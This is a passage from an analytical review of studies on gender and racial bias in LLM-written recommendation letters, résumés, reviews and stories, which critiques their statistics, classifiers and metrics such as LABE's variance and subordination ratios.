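| Prosocial | 2.83 | 2.81 | 0.92 | 2.79 | 3.27 | 0.003 |

ChatGPT's letters for Eric and Hannah were about 300 words long, and each contained six or seven agentic words and about three communal ones. Mao and colleagues still conclude that the letters contain "nuanced and systematic" gender differences, based on four significant results on other measures.

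Those results are weak evidence because each run compared 30 measures, not counting two control categories for words like "he" and "she", and Mao and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even if ChatGPT treated men and women identically, 30 tests at the 0.05 level would produce one or two significant results on average. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 19 percent chance of three or more. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0017. None of the three results for Hannah and Eric has a p-value below that.

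The prosocial result in the Alex letters comes closest to meeting it but also falls short. Prosocial words include "dependable" and "loyal", and the gap is between one and two words per letter. Thirty independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.003 or lower by chance about 9 percent of the time.

The two runs also had no differences in common. All three differences between Hannah and Eric disappeared with Alex, and the prosocial difference appeared only with Alex. Mao and colleagues suggest that a gendered name and pronoun together are a stronger signal than a pronoun alone and so lead to more gendered language. That could explain why the first three differences disappeared, but not why the prosocial one appeared only when the signal was weaker.

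Even if the differences were real, their meaning would be unclear. Mao and colleagues suggest that more auxiliary verbs, such as "can" and "has", may indicate hedging about women, but a sentence like "She has led two trials" uses an auxiliary verb without hedging. Kaplan and colleagues had treated the same category as a sign of action and expected more of it for men.

The finding of no difference in agentic words is also limited, because with 30 pairs the study had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting only gaps of about half a standard deviation or more. The published p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the agentic gap from about 0.2 points in women's favour to 0.3 points in men's. A difference of more than about one agentic word per letter is therefore unlikely for these prompts, but the study could easily have missed a smaller one.

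*Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* (2024), an earlier study of surgical training, had similar results. It gave ChatGPT descriptions of otherwise identical male and female applicants for residency in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery) and ran the letters through a calculator of gendered words. Male-associated words made up 39.15 percent of the gendered wording in letters for women and 37.85 percent in letters for men (p = 0.77). The applicant's school, research and other activities did change the balance significantly. The details a user gives about an applicant may therefore affect the wording more than the applicant's gender.

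### Letters drafted from a referee's notes

Medical faculty who use chat models usually give them plenty of material. In *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges, a urology professor describes dictating observations in no particular order and having the model organise them. The sample notes describe a student as kind, compassionate, very intelligent and unusually independent. Another physician writes the letter first and uses the model only to correct the prose.

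Stereotypes can then enter through the notes. If a referee's notes mention kindness for women and independence for men, a model that follows them closely will preserve the difference. Matched prompts cannot detect this, because they hold the notes constant. Good notes also leave the model less to invent than a name alone, as in Kaplan and colleagues' prompts, where it must make up all the other details.

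Any bias the model adds may be hard to notice in a letter that reads well. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, faculty rated residency letters on a five-point scale, and AI-written letters averaged 4.14, compared with 3.29 for traditional ones. The AI letters averaged 4.17 for applicants in a "lower quality" group and 4.13 for those in a "higher quality" group, while the traditional letters separated the two groups by 0.78 points. If referees relied on such drafts, a bigger problem than bias might be that readers could no longer tell strong applicants from weak ones, whatever their gender.

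### Race, mostly from résumés

Neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues tested the effect of race, and both name this as a gap in their work. *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, a conference paper from April 2026, varied the race suggested by fictional students' names, the students' gender, and whether the prompt described them as, for example, analytical or kind. The researchers used gendered and racial dictionaries, coded the letters' themes and asked faculty to guess the applicants' race and gender. They report that the letters changed with details as slight as a last name. Their abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the changes were or which groups they favoured.

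Résumés written by models, which also contain invented details, provide more evidence. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, GPT's résumés gave Asian men computing jobs and Black and Hispanic women service jobs. For *Exploring Covert Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT-4o write résumés for ethnic minority and majority candidates, removed everything that identified the group and compared the résumés in pairs. The majority candidate's résumé won 80 percent of the time. Since the identifying details were gone, the difference must lie in the experience and skills that the model included.

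*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, a German study from September 2026, counted words in model-written résumés to compare those for men and women and those for people with German and Turkish names. It found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words and no substantial ethnic difference in length. Word counts don't measure how senior the described work is, so the résumés could still differ in that.

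These résumé results are about the opportunities a text implies, not whether it shows someone acting and deciding. They give a reason to test the effect of race in letters, but they cannot replace that test.

### Has the gap closed?

In 2023, Wan and colleagues found a clear gap in agency in GPT-3.5's letters, and in 2025, Mao and colleagues found none in ChatGPT-5.0's. This does not establish that OpenAI fixed the problem, because the two studies differ in almost everything besides the model.

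| | Wan and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 and Alpaca | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-5.0 |
| Applicants | mostly performers and writers | researchers and colleagues | trainee surgeons |
| Facts supplied | a biography (main test) | none | a description of the applicant and referee |
| Sign of gender | name and pronouns | name only | name and pronouns, or pronouns only |
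| Measure of agency | share of sentences | share of words | share of words |
| Letters | 10,256 (main test) | 1,400 | 120 |

Kaplan and colleagues' study is the better comparison for the new model because it used the same two dictionaries. Its prompts about a research position are the closest to a residency application, and GPT-3.5's responses to them in 2023 showed no significant difference in agentic or communal words either, so this comparison shows no visible change. The gaps in 2023 appeared in letters for awards, which Mao and colleagues did not request.

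Sample size is another obstacle. Wan and colleagues found a gap of 0.27 standard deviations in sentences. A gap of that size in the agentic words of Mao and colleagues' letters would be about half a word per letter, and a study of 30 pairs would detect it only about one time in four. Mao and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with no gap and with one as large as Wan and colleagues found.

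The way a prompt indicates gender may also affect the results. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues tested 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group, such as a name, had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses. The choice of cue could change both the size and the direction of the apparent bias.

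Research on decisions gives similar reason for caution. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and the order of the candidates had as large an effect as any demographic difference they measured. They also planted artificial disparities of known size to check that their method would detect them. None of the letter studies described here included such a check, though a researcher could easily add one by inserting one extra agentic word into every man's letter and seeing whether the test detected the difference.

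An improvement since 2023 is plausible, because developers have worked on bias and the newer model's averages are nearly equal. To confirm it, someone would have to give the old prompts to a current model and score both sets of letters the same way. Kaplan and colleagues have published their letters, prompts and word lists, which this test could reuse.

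## Biographies, reviews and letters compared by race and gender together, from 2024

Most of the letter studies compared only men with women, and several counted words from lists. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) tried to improve on both points with the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE). This benchmark uses prompts that vary race and gender together, and it scores whole sentences with an agency classifier. The paper's final version appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025.

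### 5,400 prompts

The benchmark contains prompts for biographies, letters of recommendation and reviews of professors. The prompts describe 40 imaginary people, with five first names for each combination of four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and two genders. For biographies and letters, Wan and Chang combined each person with five ages from 20 to 60 and twelve occupations, such as student, chef and podcaster, which gave 2,400 prompts of each kind. For reviews, they combined each person with 15 university departments, which gave 600 prompts.

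A typical prompt asks for a detailed reference letter for Keisha, "a 40 year old Black female chef", and gives no other details, so the model has to invent her whole career. The prompt also states race and gender outright, unlike those in studies that only changed a name. This makes the cue clear, but the model may respond to it as a request to write about identity.

Wan and Chang ran the prompts three times on each of three models: a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Developers have since replaced all three, so the results describe the chat models of 2023 and early 2024.

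### A classifier trained on paraphrases

To get labeled sentences for training the classifier, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of a set of sentences from Wikipedia biographies twice, once in an agentic style and once in a communal style. The instructions defined agentic as "more achievement-oriented" and communal as "more social or service-oriented". In the accompanying example, the agentic version describes someone who was in charge of people and projects for seven years, while the communal version says the person was part of various teams and projects for that time.

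Two people then labelled every sentence as agentic, communal or neutral. The final label was the majority among their two labels and the style GPT-3.5 had been asked to use. After the researchers removed ambiguous sentences, 3,724 remained, 1,914 agentic and 1,810 communal. Writing each sentence in both styles kept the classifier from learning, for example, that any sentence about a nurse is communal.

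Wan and Chang trained BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, on 80 percent of the sentences and tested it on 373 others. It labelled 91.69 percent of them correctly. The classifier from the 2023 study of Kelly's and Joseph's letters labelled 66.49 percent correctly. A program that scores positive and negative feeling got 52.28 percent right, and one that matches words against agentic and communal lists got 46.65 percent right.

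Word matching seems to have scored low because it called every test sentence communal. Of the 373 sentences, 174 are communal, so a program that always answered "communal" would get exactly the 46.65 percent accuracy and the F1 scores that the paper reports for word matching. The word matcher probably found few listed words and treated ties as communal. The test shows that these lists are useless for labelling single sentences, but it doesn't show how well word lists work in studies that compare hundreds of whole letters, where even rare words add up.

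The classifier's 91.69 percent accuracy is probably too high, because the test sentences came from the same model, under the same instructions, as the training sentences, and the ambiguous ones had been removed. Real letters contain many plain facts and sentences that mix achievement with kindness, and this classifier, like the one from 2023, has no neutral label for them. Its accuracy on such text could be much lower.

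### From sentences to a disparity

The benchmark has two metrics. One describes a single group's texts, and subtracts the average percentage of communal sentences from the average percentage of agentic ones:

gap = % agentic − % communal

Wan and Chang call this a "ratio gap", although it is a difference. Since every sentence gets one of two labels, the gap equals twice the percentage of agentic sentences minus 100. If two groups' gaps differ by 10, their percentages of agentic sentences therefore differ by 5 points.

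The other metric is the variance of the gap across groups, which measures how far apart the groups are:

variance = sum of (group's gap − average gap)² / (number of groups − 1)

Here are four invented models.

| Invented model | Men: agentic | Men: gap | Women: agentic | Women: gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours men | 60% | 20 | 50% | 0 | 200 |
| Favours women | 50% | 0 | 60% | 20 | 200 |
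| Favours men, mostly communal | 20% | −60 | 10% | −80 | 200 |
| Treats both alike | 55% | 10 | 55% | 10 | 0 |

In the top row, the average gap is 10 and each group is 10 away from it, so the variance is (100 + 100) / 1 = 200. The model that favours women has the same variance, because the variance measures the size of a disparity but not its direction. The groups' own averages show which group comes off worse. The variance also does not reflect how agentic the texts are overall. Because it squares the differences, halving the distance between men and women cuts the variance to a quarter, from 200 to 50.

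Because each sentence must get one of two labels, the gap can be low because a text leaves out what someone did or because it adds praise for their warmth. A letter with six sentences about a chef's achievements and four about her kindness has a gap of 20 percentage points. If the referee adds two more sentences about her kindness, the gap falls to 0, although the letter still reports every achievement.

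### Men and women, in every racial group

Texts about men had a larger share of agentic sentences than texts about women in all nine combinations of model and kind of text. The differences ranged from 3.3 percentage points in GPT-3.5's reviews to 5.8 in Llama 3's, which is about one sentence in a text of 20. The paper's tables give no margins of error, but the direction was the same in all 36 comparisons within racial groups (four groups in each of the nine combinations).

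The results by race are less uniform. Texts about Black people were the least agentic in seven of the nine combinations, and texts about Hispanic people in the other two. Texts about White people were the most agentic in six, and texts about Asian people in three. The differences in letters were often slight. In GPT-3.5's letters, 57.5 percent of sentences about White people were agentic, compared with 54.5 percent of those about Black people. In Llama 3's reviews, the share ranged more widely, from 42.6 percent for White professors to 32.7 percent for Black professors.

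The table shows the percentage of agentic sentences in the reviews, where the racial differences were generally largest.

| Professor | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 36.0 | 47.9 | 44.3 |
| White woman | 33.2 | 44.4 | 40.9 |
| Black man | 32.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 |
| Black woman | 30.7 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| Hispanic man | 38.5 | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| Hispanic woman | 33.2 | 35.6 | 35.5 |
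| Asian man | 37.8 | 44.1 | 47.4 |
| Asian woman | 34.0 | 40.1 | 36.3 |

Black women had the lowest agency scores in texts by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and Hispanic women had the lowest in texts by Mistral. In a ten-sentence review by Llama 3, a Black woman would get about three agentic sentences and a White man between four and five. Across the nine combinations of model and text type, Black women came last in five and Hispanic women in four. White men came first in five, Asian men in three and Hispanic men in one. The paper's title fits these results loosely, and Hispanic women deserve more attention than they get in it.

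How much race and gender mattered also depended on the kind of text. In letters by GPT-3.5 and Mistral, every racial group of men scored above every racial group of women. In reviews by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, however, Black men scored below White women.

A low score is harder to interpret for a Black woman professor. The classifier learned to treat service to others as communal, so it might well give that label to an invented sentence such as "She founded a mentoring scheme for students who are the first in their families to attend university," even though the woman is acting and deciding. Cheng and colleagues had found "community" among the words that marked GPT's personas of Black people. If the models often praised Black women for mentoring and community work, reviews of these women would score low even when they described women who were in charge. Someone would have to read a sample to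 tell such reviews from ones in which Black women really do less, because both would lower the published averages.

The sample of names is another weakness. ChatGPT chose the five names for each group, and as with Mary and James, the results may depend on which names were used. Repeating the prompts three times reduces chance differences between runs but does not reduce the effect of particular names.

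### Do race and gender compound?

Wan and Chang conclude that the models show much more bias on race and gender together, which they call intersectional bias, than on either alone. The table shows the variances behind this conclusion. Its last column, calculated from the published variances, gives the intersectional variance expected if the race and gender differences simply added up, with women scoring lower than men by the same amount in every racial group. For four racial groups and two genders, that variance is (6 × race variance + 4 × gender variance) / 7.

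| Model and text | Gender | Race | Both, as reported | Both, if they simply add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 38.1 | 47.8 | 66.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5, reviews | 22.3 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 43.6 | 8.0 | 32.2 | 31.8 |
| Mistral, biographies | 60.3 | 30.0 | 61.4 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, reviews | 36.6 | 48.3 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Mistral, letters | 59.1 | 7.9 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
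| Llama 3, biographies | 37.1 | 26.8 | 47.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3, reviews | 68.3 | 85.5 | 125.0 | 112.3 |
| Llama 3, letters | 44.9 | 26.3 | 49.9 | 48.2 |

The last two columns are close in every row, so most of the apparent extra intersectional bias comes from the arithmetic. Groups that differ in two ways usually spread out more than groups that differ in one. In the letters by GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the combined variance is lower than the variance for gender.

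Black women tend to score near the bottom because the models give less agency to women and to Black people. There is little sign that being both lowers their scores further. In six of the nine combinations, the difference between men and women was smallest among Black people, while in seven it was largest among Hispanic people. The effects of race and gender depart most from simple addition in Llama 3's reviews, where men led women by 11 percentage points among Asian professors and by 3 among Hispanic ones.

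Squaring also affects the paper's ranking of the models. The variance, averaged over the three kinds of text and over gender, race and the two combined, was 56.8 for Llama 3, 45.8 for Mistral and 34.4 for GPT-3.5, so Wan and Chang call Llama 3 the most biased. It ranks as most biased because of the reviews, where its variance averaged 92.9, compared with 49.4 for Mistral and 24.6 for GPT-3.5. Its variance was also slightly higher than the others' in letters, but it was the lowest of the three in biographies, although the text of an earlier version of the paper lists biographies among Llama 3's worst results. The reviews make up a ninth of the prompts but a third of the average. Without them, Llama 3 would rank as the least biased model by a small margin.

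The paper also tests ways to reduce the disparities, including a fairness instruction, which often made them larger, and a method that rewrites communal sentences.

### Are the models more biased than people?

Wan and Chang also report that models tend to show more gender bias than human writers. They compared the models' texts with three existing collections. The table gives the share of agentic sentences in texts about men minus the share in texts about women, in percentage points.

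| Text | Comparison text | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 5.1 (written by people) | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Professor reviews | 0.9 (written by people) | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Letters | 2.3 (written by models) | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

Wan and Chang found no large public collection of real recommendation letters, so for comparison they used letters that chat models had written from Wikipedia biographies in the 2023 study. They defend these as a proxy because a real referee also starts from detailed knowledge of a person. But models wrote these letters too, so they probably carry some of the same habits. The row suggests that the gender gap may be about half as large when a model works from a biography as when it has to invent a career. That would fit the view that good notes leave a model less room for stereotypes, although the two sets of letters also differ in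 the people they describe and in the models that wrote them.

In biographies, the human texts had a larger gender gap than two of the three models. The third model, Mistral, had a gap less than half a percentage point larger than the human one. The human texts were 240 biographies for each of 28 professions, half about men and half about women. They match the prompts poorly, because only two occupations, comedian and model, appear in both sets. The choice of professions strongly affects the gap, since men led by almost 16 points among pastors but women led by almost 9 among painters. Real biographies also report real careers, which may differ between men and women, whereas the models were given the same facts about both and made up the rest.

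The remaining texts, the professor reviews, have a small overall gap that seems to support the claim, but it averages over departments whose gaps vary widely in size and direction. Women led in six of the 15 departments. The reviews came from RateMyProfessors, a website where students rate their teachers, and included 2,069 reviews of men but only 447 of women. In accounting, men led by 22 percentage points, based on 20 reviews of women. In economics, women led by more than 9 points, based on 10 reviews of women.

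A more basic problem with the reviews is that students often write about exams and homework. The classifier was trained on polished biographical sentences, and it has to label a sentence like "the final is brutal" as either agentic or communal. If it usually labels such sentences agentic, they will raise the scores of men and women alike and hide much of the difference in how students describe the person. This could help explain why it labelled about 78 percent of the sentences in student reviews as agentic, compared with 33 to 44 percent in the models' reviews, though the models may also write warmer reviews of everybody. The comparison would be more convincing if it included only sentences about the professor.

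Models and people were about equally biased in one comparison with human writing. People were less biased in the other, but its measure is questionable. Neither result shows that models are less biased than people. There is no comparison on race, because Wan and Chang found no public collection that recorded the race of the people described. The claim that models exaggerate human bias therefore cannot be extended to Black women, the group named in the paper's title.

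### The same classifiers on newer models

The obvious way to update the results would be to run the 5,400 prompts on current models. The closest studies from 2026 reused a classifier but used different prompts.

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, used the classifier trained on the 3,724 sentences. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the Llama in the benchmark, write career plans for undergraduates. Each undergraduate's biography had a male and a female version, with 100 names for each gender. In the system prompt (standing instructions that a user doesn't normally see), they told the model to rely on experience and skills rather than gender stereotypes. On average, 61.0 percent of sentences were agentic in the plans for men and 59.1 percent in those for women, which was not a significant difference with 400 plans for each gender (p = 0.105).

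Hossain and colleagues also had 40 students write such plans without AI, half about a man and half about a woman. The figures were 75.0 percent for men and 63.2 percent for women, a significant difference (p = 0.045). The students showed a larger gender gap than the model in this experiment, but the comparison isn't fair, because only the model was told to avoid stereotypes. With only 20 plans for each gender, the students' true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 23 points. The comparison is still better controlled than the one with RateMyProfessors, because the students and the model worked from the same biographies.

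The study did not vary race, and a small gap in career plans does not mean that newer models have stopped associating men with agency in other tasks. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, used more communal language in messages to women and more agentic language in messages to men. However, another model judged the wording, and the women and men were the recipients, not the people described.

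The largest later study of race and gender together, *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), is about job applications. The researchers gave four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B) artificial résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. The names, 40 for each group, signalled the same eight combinations of race and gender as in the benchmark. Each model summarised the applicant in three factual sentences and a fourth explaining how the applicant suited a job. The researchers analysed 928,568 summaries and scored the last sentence of each for agency on a scale from 0 to 1.

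No group scored consistently lower than the others. Even for the pairs of groups where large changes were most common, average scores differed by at most about 0.002. On average, the model did not describe the applicant as less active when the name was a Black woman's rather than a White man's.

The task made such a difference unlikely, because each résumé supplied the facts and the instructions required neutral wording such as "they" and prohibited mention of sensitive attributes. The benchmark's prompts, by contrast, stated race and gender and gave no career details. The models also differ, so the change from a clear gap to almost none may be due to the task, the models or both.

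Individual summaries were less stable than the averages. Nghiem and colleagues ran each prompt twice with the same name and measured how much the agency score changed. Five percent of these repeats produced what they counted as a large change. Changing the name to one from another group produced a large change up to 10 percent of the time with Gemma and slightly more than 5 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini. These changes went in both directions about equally. In roughly three-quarters or more of the cases where a different name produced a large change, rerunning the prompt with the same name did too.

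One of their examples also shows how much the scores can differ between similar texts. For the same applicant to a chief executive's job, Llama praised the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board and communicate under an Asian woman's name, and the text scored 0.08. Under a Black man's name, it listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", and the text scored 0.90. The tone differs somewhat, but few readers would call the first almost wholly communal and the second almost wholly agentic. The classifier may explain the gap. Nghiem and colleagues used a public one, *language-agency-classifier*, which emmatliu (2024) released with a link to the 2023 letter paper. It may therefore be the older classifier, which labeled only 66.49 percent of Wan and Chang's test sentences correctly.

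The scores were still somewhat related to how models judged the applicants. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma read the last sentence of summaries written by Gemma and rate the applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. When two versions of a sentence were at opposite ends of the agency scale, GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed by about 1.4 points more than when the versions had equal agency scores, and Gemma's by about 2.4 points more. Most versions differed far less in agency, and differences in agency and subjectivity together explained only 9 to 17 percent of the variation in how far the ratings diverged.

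## Who is cast as the subordinate when the prompt names no group, from 2024

The prompts for letters and biographies stated or implied who the text was about. People who ask a chatbot for a story seldom specify every character, so the model fills in the details. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) studies what models fill in when given open-ended prompts, which don't specify anyone's race, gender or sexual orientation. Half of the prompts describe two people, one of whom depends on the other.

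### One hundred prompts and five models

Between August and November 2023, the researchers collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times.

The prompts cover 50 situations: 15 at school, 15 at work and 20 between romantic partners, friends or siblings. Each situation has a neutral version, such as a student who excels in science class or two partners who go on a date. In the other version, a star student mentors a struggling one, a doctor treats a patient, or one partner pays the bill for both. Shieh and colleagues call the mentor, doctor or payer dominant and the other character subordinate. Some subordinate roles, such as a customer who tries to steal, are much worse than others, such as a friend who learns a new hobby.

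The prompt specifies which character helps the other, so the model's main choice is whom to cast in each role. The study therefore isolates casting better than the earlier research on plots did, but it doesn't measure how often a model would invent a struggling student without being asked to.

A 2025 revision of the paper, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, says that the stories come from "base models", which in this field usually means models before alignment training. But the researchers used the default settings that consumers get, and ChatGPT and Claude were aligned chat products, so the results concern aligned models. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 version in *Nature Communications*. The stories all date from 2023.

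### Inferring gender from pronouns and race from names

The researchers used GPT-3.5 to extract each character's name and the words that indicated gender. At first the model found only 80 percent of the gender words, partly because it often couldn't tell whether "they" meant one person or several. After further training on 150 hand-labelled stories, it found 97 percent in a test on 4,600 others. Words such as "she" and "wife" marked a character as a woman, "he" and "husband" as a man, and "they" and "Mx" as nonbinary. This method can't identify trans characters who use "he" or "she".

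The researchers inferred race from first names, because about 91 percent of the responses gave no surname. They used the names and self-reported race of 27.4 million people in Florida's voter records to calculate what share of people with each first name belonged to each racial group. Of the voters named John, 88.0 percent are White. To account for the rest, the researchers used fractional counting, in which each character named John adds 0.88 to the count of White characters and a total of 0.12 to the counts of other groups. Three characters named John, James and Elizabeth add 0.880, 0.868 and 0.755 to the White count, for a total of about 2.5.

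If a model called every character John, this method would count 88 percent of its characters as White. The small non-White fractions assigned to common English names add up to many "minority" characters whom few readers would recognise as such. Conversely, the method counts a Black character called James as mostly White, even if the story says he is Black.

Names are also a poor guide to the race of some individual characters. The researchers present Charlie, who tutors an Egyptian student called Ahmed in a story by GPT-4, as an example of a white saviour, but by their own figures only about 31 percent of people called Charlie are White.

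The method is weakest for Native Americans. No name in the stories had more than about a 10 percent chance of belonging to a Native American, and the researchers treat this as evidence of omission. But few first names in the voter records are distinctively Native American, so a model could write about many Native Americans without using such a name. A word search gives better evidence. "Native American" described or referred to people in only 109 of the 500,000 stories, and in 68 of these, Native Americans were a historical topic students learned about in class.

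### Who appears in the neutral stories

The representation ratio compares the neutral stories with the population:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the US population

By fractional counting, 71.0 percent of characters in GPT-3.5's school stories were White, 1.21 times the White share of the US population (58.9 percent). The White share of characters reached 84.1 percent in PaLM 2's stories about relationships. For every racial minority, the median ratio of story share to population share across the models was below 1, from 0.66 for Pacific Islanders to 0.22 for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, both in stories about work.

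For the last figure, the researchers could not use the US census, which did not yet count people of Middle Eastern or North African origin separately. They instead used this group's share of living people with Wikipedia biographies, about 3.8 percent. Wikipedia covers the whole world, so that share doesn't show how many such characters to expect in stories about Americans.

Women were slightly over-represented, with a ratio of 1.07, and were especially common as students in every model's stories except GPT-4's. Nonbinary characters had a ratio of 0.10. Fewer than 3 percent of the neutral stories about romantic partners showed a couple other than a man and a woman. The ratio was 0.28 for couples of two women and 0.04 for couples of two nonbinary people. The comparison figures for couples are rough because they come from a survey of individuals' sexual orientation. The researchers left out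 bisexual respondents and divided those who chose "something else" equally among three kinds of couple with a nonbinary partner. Still, different assumptions would probably not change the finding that the models rarely wrote about couples other than a man and a woman unless prompted.

### Juan, Maria, Sarah and John

For the prompts with unequal roles, the researchers used a second measure:

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

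A ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often in the weaker role. Claude 2.0 wrote 15,000 stories about a star student and a struggling one. In the best-known example, from a conference summary of the study, Shieh and colleagues report that the model made Juan the struggling student 1,380 times (9.2 percent of the stories) and the star once (0.007 percent), a ratio of 1,380.

The table shows how often some names appeared in each role in the five models' stories. Of the stories with unequal roles, 75,000 are about school, 75,000 are about work and 100,000 are about relationships.

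| Name | School: dominant | School: subordinate | Work: dominant | Work: subordinate | Relationships: dominant | Relationships: subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 6,822 | 5,193 | 12,072 | 7,563 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 9,659 | 2,872 | 17,565 | 4,013 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 333 | 4,087 | 1,561 | 2,439 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 0 | 186 | 115 | 965 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 1 | 154 | 10 | 36 |
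| Amari | 1,251 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Priya | 52 | 21 | 0 | 490 | 0 | 10 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 36 |

Maria was the struggling student in 18 percent of the school stories and the star in 0.5 percent. Sarah and John were also often struggling students, together filling that role more than three times as often as Juan, Jamal, Amari, Priya and Ahmed combined. But Sarah and John were stars even more often, while Juan and Ahmed hardly ever were. White readers would therefore find both stars and struggling students who share their background, while Hispanic readers would find mostly struggling students.

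Some of these stories take place in a language class. In one by Claude 2.0, John is the best student in Spanish and tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and speaks Spanish as her first language. Language classes don't explain the whole pattern, though. In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) found that about 30 percent of Maria's school stories were about science, technology, engineering or maths, and that she struggled in about 93 percent of her school stories across all subjects.

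### Women lead at school but less often at work

The models cast women as subordinate in some settings but not others. At school, women were the star student more often than the struggling one in every subject, including maths. White women had a median subordination ratio of 0.25 there, meaning that their share of the struggling students was a quarter of their share of the stars. At work, women as a whole appeared more often in the weaker role, and White men appeared more often in the stronger one (0.69). White women also held the stronger role more often in relationships (0.73), though not in the stories by GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

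The combined effect of race and gender depended on the setting. Asian women had ratios of 0.45 at school, 3.75 at work and 2.18 in relationships. Asian men had ratios of 7.70 at school and 1.46 in relationships, and their ratio of 0.86 at work did not differ significantly from 1. Asian women fared better than Asian men at school but worse at work, so the effects of race and gender don't simply add up here, whereas they mostly did in the letters and biographies.

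In 14,282 stories about a man and a woman with unequal finances, the man was in the stronger position 66.4 percent of the time. The researchers contrast this with a nonbinary character called Alex, who depended on a partner's money in all 32 of the character's stories about finances. But this is only one name, and across all the stories about relationships, the nonbinary Alex had the stronger role 24 times and the weaker one 46 times.

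There is even less evidence on gay and transgender characters. Only 12 of the 500,000 stories used either word for a character. Ten of these put the character in the weaker role, and none in the stronger one. Several were about young people who became homeless after coming out, which resembles the portrayals of minorities as victims in other studies. The low count is good evidence that the models rarely mentioned such characters, but 12 stories are too few to judge reliably how the models usually portrayed them.

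### What subordinate characters do

Counts of roles don't show how active the characters are, because a subordinate character can still have agency. Shieh and colleagues also read samples of the stories. In one by Claude 2.0, Jamal loses his job and can't feed his three children. A social worker named Sara petitions a food bank, enrols the children for free meals and negotiates with the power company, while Jamal is amazed by her persistence. The researchers point out that Jamal never tries to help himself.

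Jamal's passivity comes partly from the prompt, which asked for a social worker who finds resources for a client in need. A client called John might have been just as passive. The study doesn't compare what Jamal and John do when both are clients, so it doesn't show that race affects agency beyond influencing who is cast as the client.

Dominant roles can also be stereotyped. Characters described as Native American were dominant in 19 stories and subordinate in eight, a favourable subordination ratio. But in 18 of those 19 stories they were teaching a traditional hobby, such as making dreamcatchers.

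### What the large ratios mean

The study's abstract reports that minority characters are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to appear in a subordinated way. This is true of some names and groups in some models' stories, but the size of these ratios is not very informative. Juan was the star only once in Claude's stories. His ratio would have been 690 if he had been the star twice and 276 if he had been the star five times. Claude plainly cast him in the weaker role far more often, but with a count of one, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 250 to more than 50,000, even if the stories are independent of each other.

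If a name never appears in one of the roles, the ratio cannot be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. For individual names, the researchers used Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number, usually one, to each count. Ahmed's counts of 134 struggling students and 0 stars then become 135 and 1. If the researchers had collected twice as many stories and still found no star called Ahmed, his ratio would have about doubled without any change in the models' behaviour. The difference between the two percentages is more stable. It is 9.2 points for Juan in Claude's school stories and 0.2 points for Ahmed across all five models, although both ratios look extreme.

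The largest published figures for groups are medians. The researchers calculated the subordination ratio for all names with more than a 1 percent chance of belonging to a racial group, then for those above 2 percent, and so on up to 100, and took the median of these ratios. This gives more influence to names that readers strongly associate with one group. The median for Hispanic male students in Claude's stories is 1,308.6, so close to Juan's own ratio that this one name probably accounts for most of it.

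A favoured name can also have the opposite effect. PaLM 2 wrote all 1,251 stories with Amari as a star student, so one model's frequent use of one name makes Black girls look successful at school. The models used only 2,928 different first names for more than 612,000 named characters. A thousand answers to the same prompt are therefore less independent than stories by a thousand different authors, and the study's very small p-values show mainly that each model followed consistent patterns.

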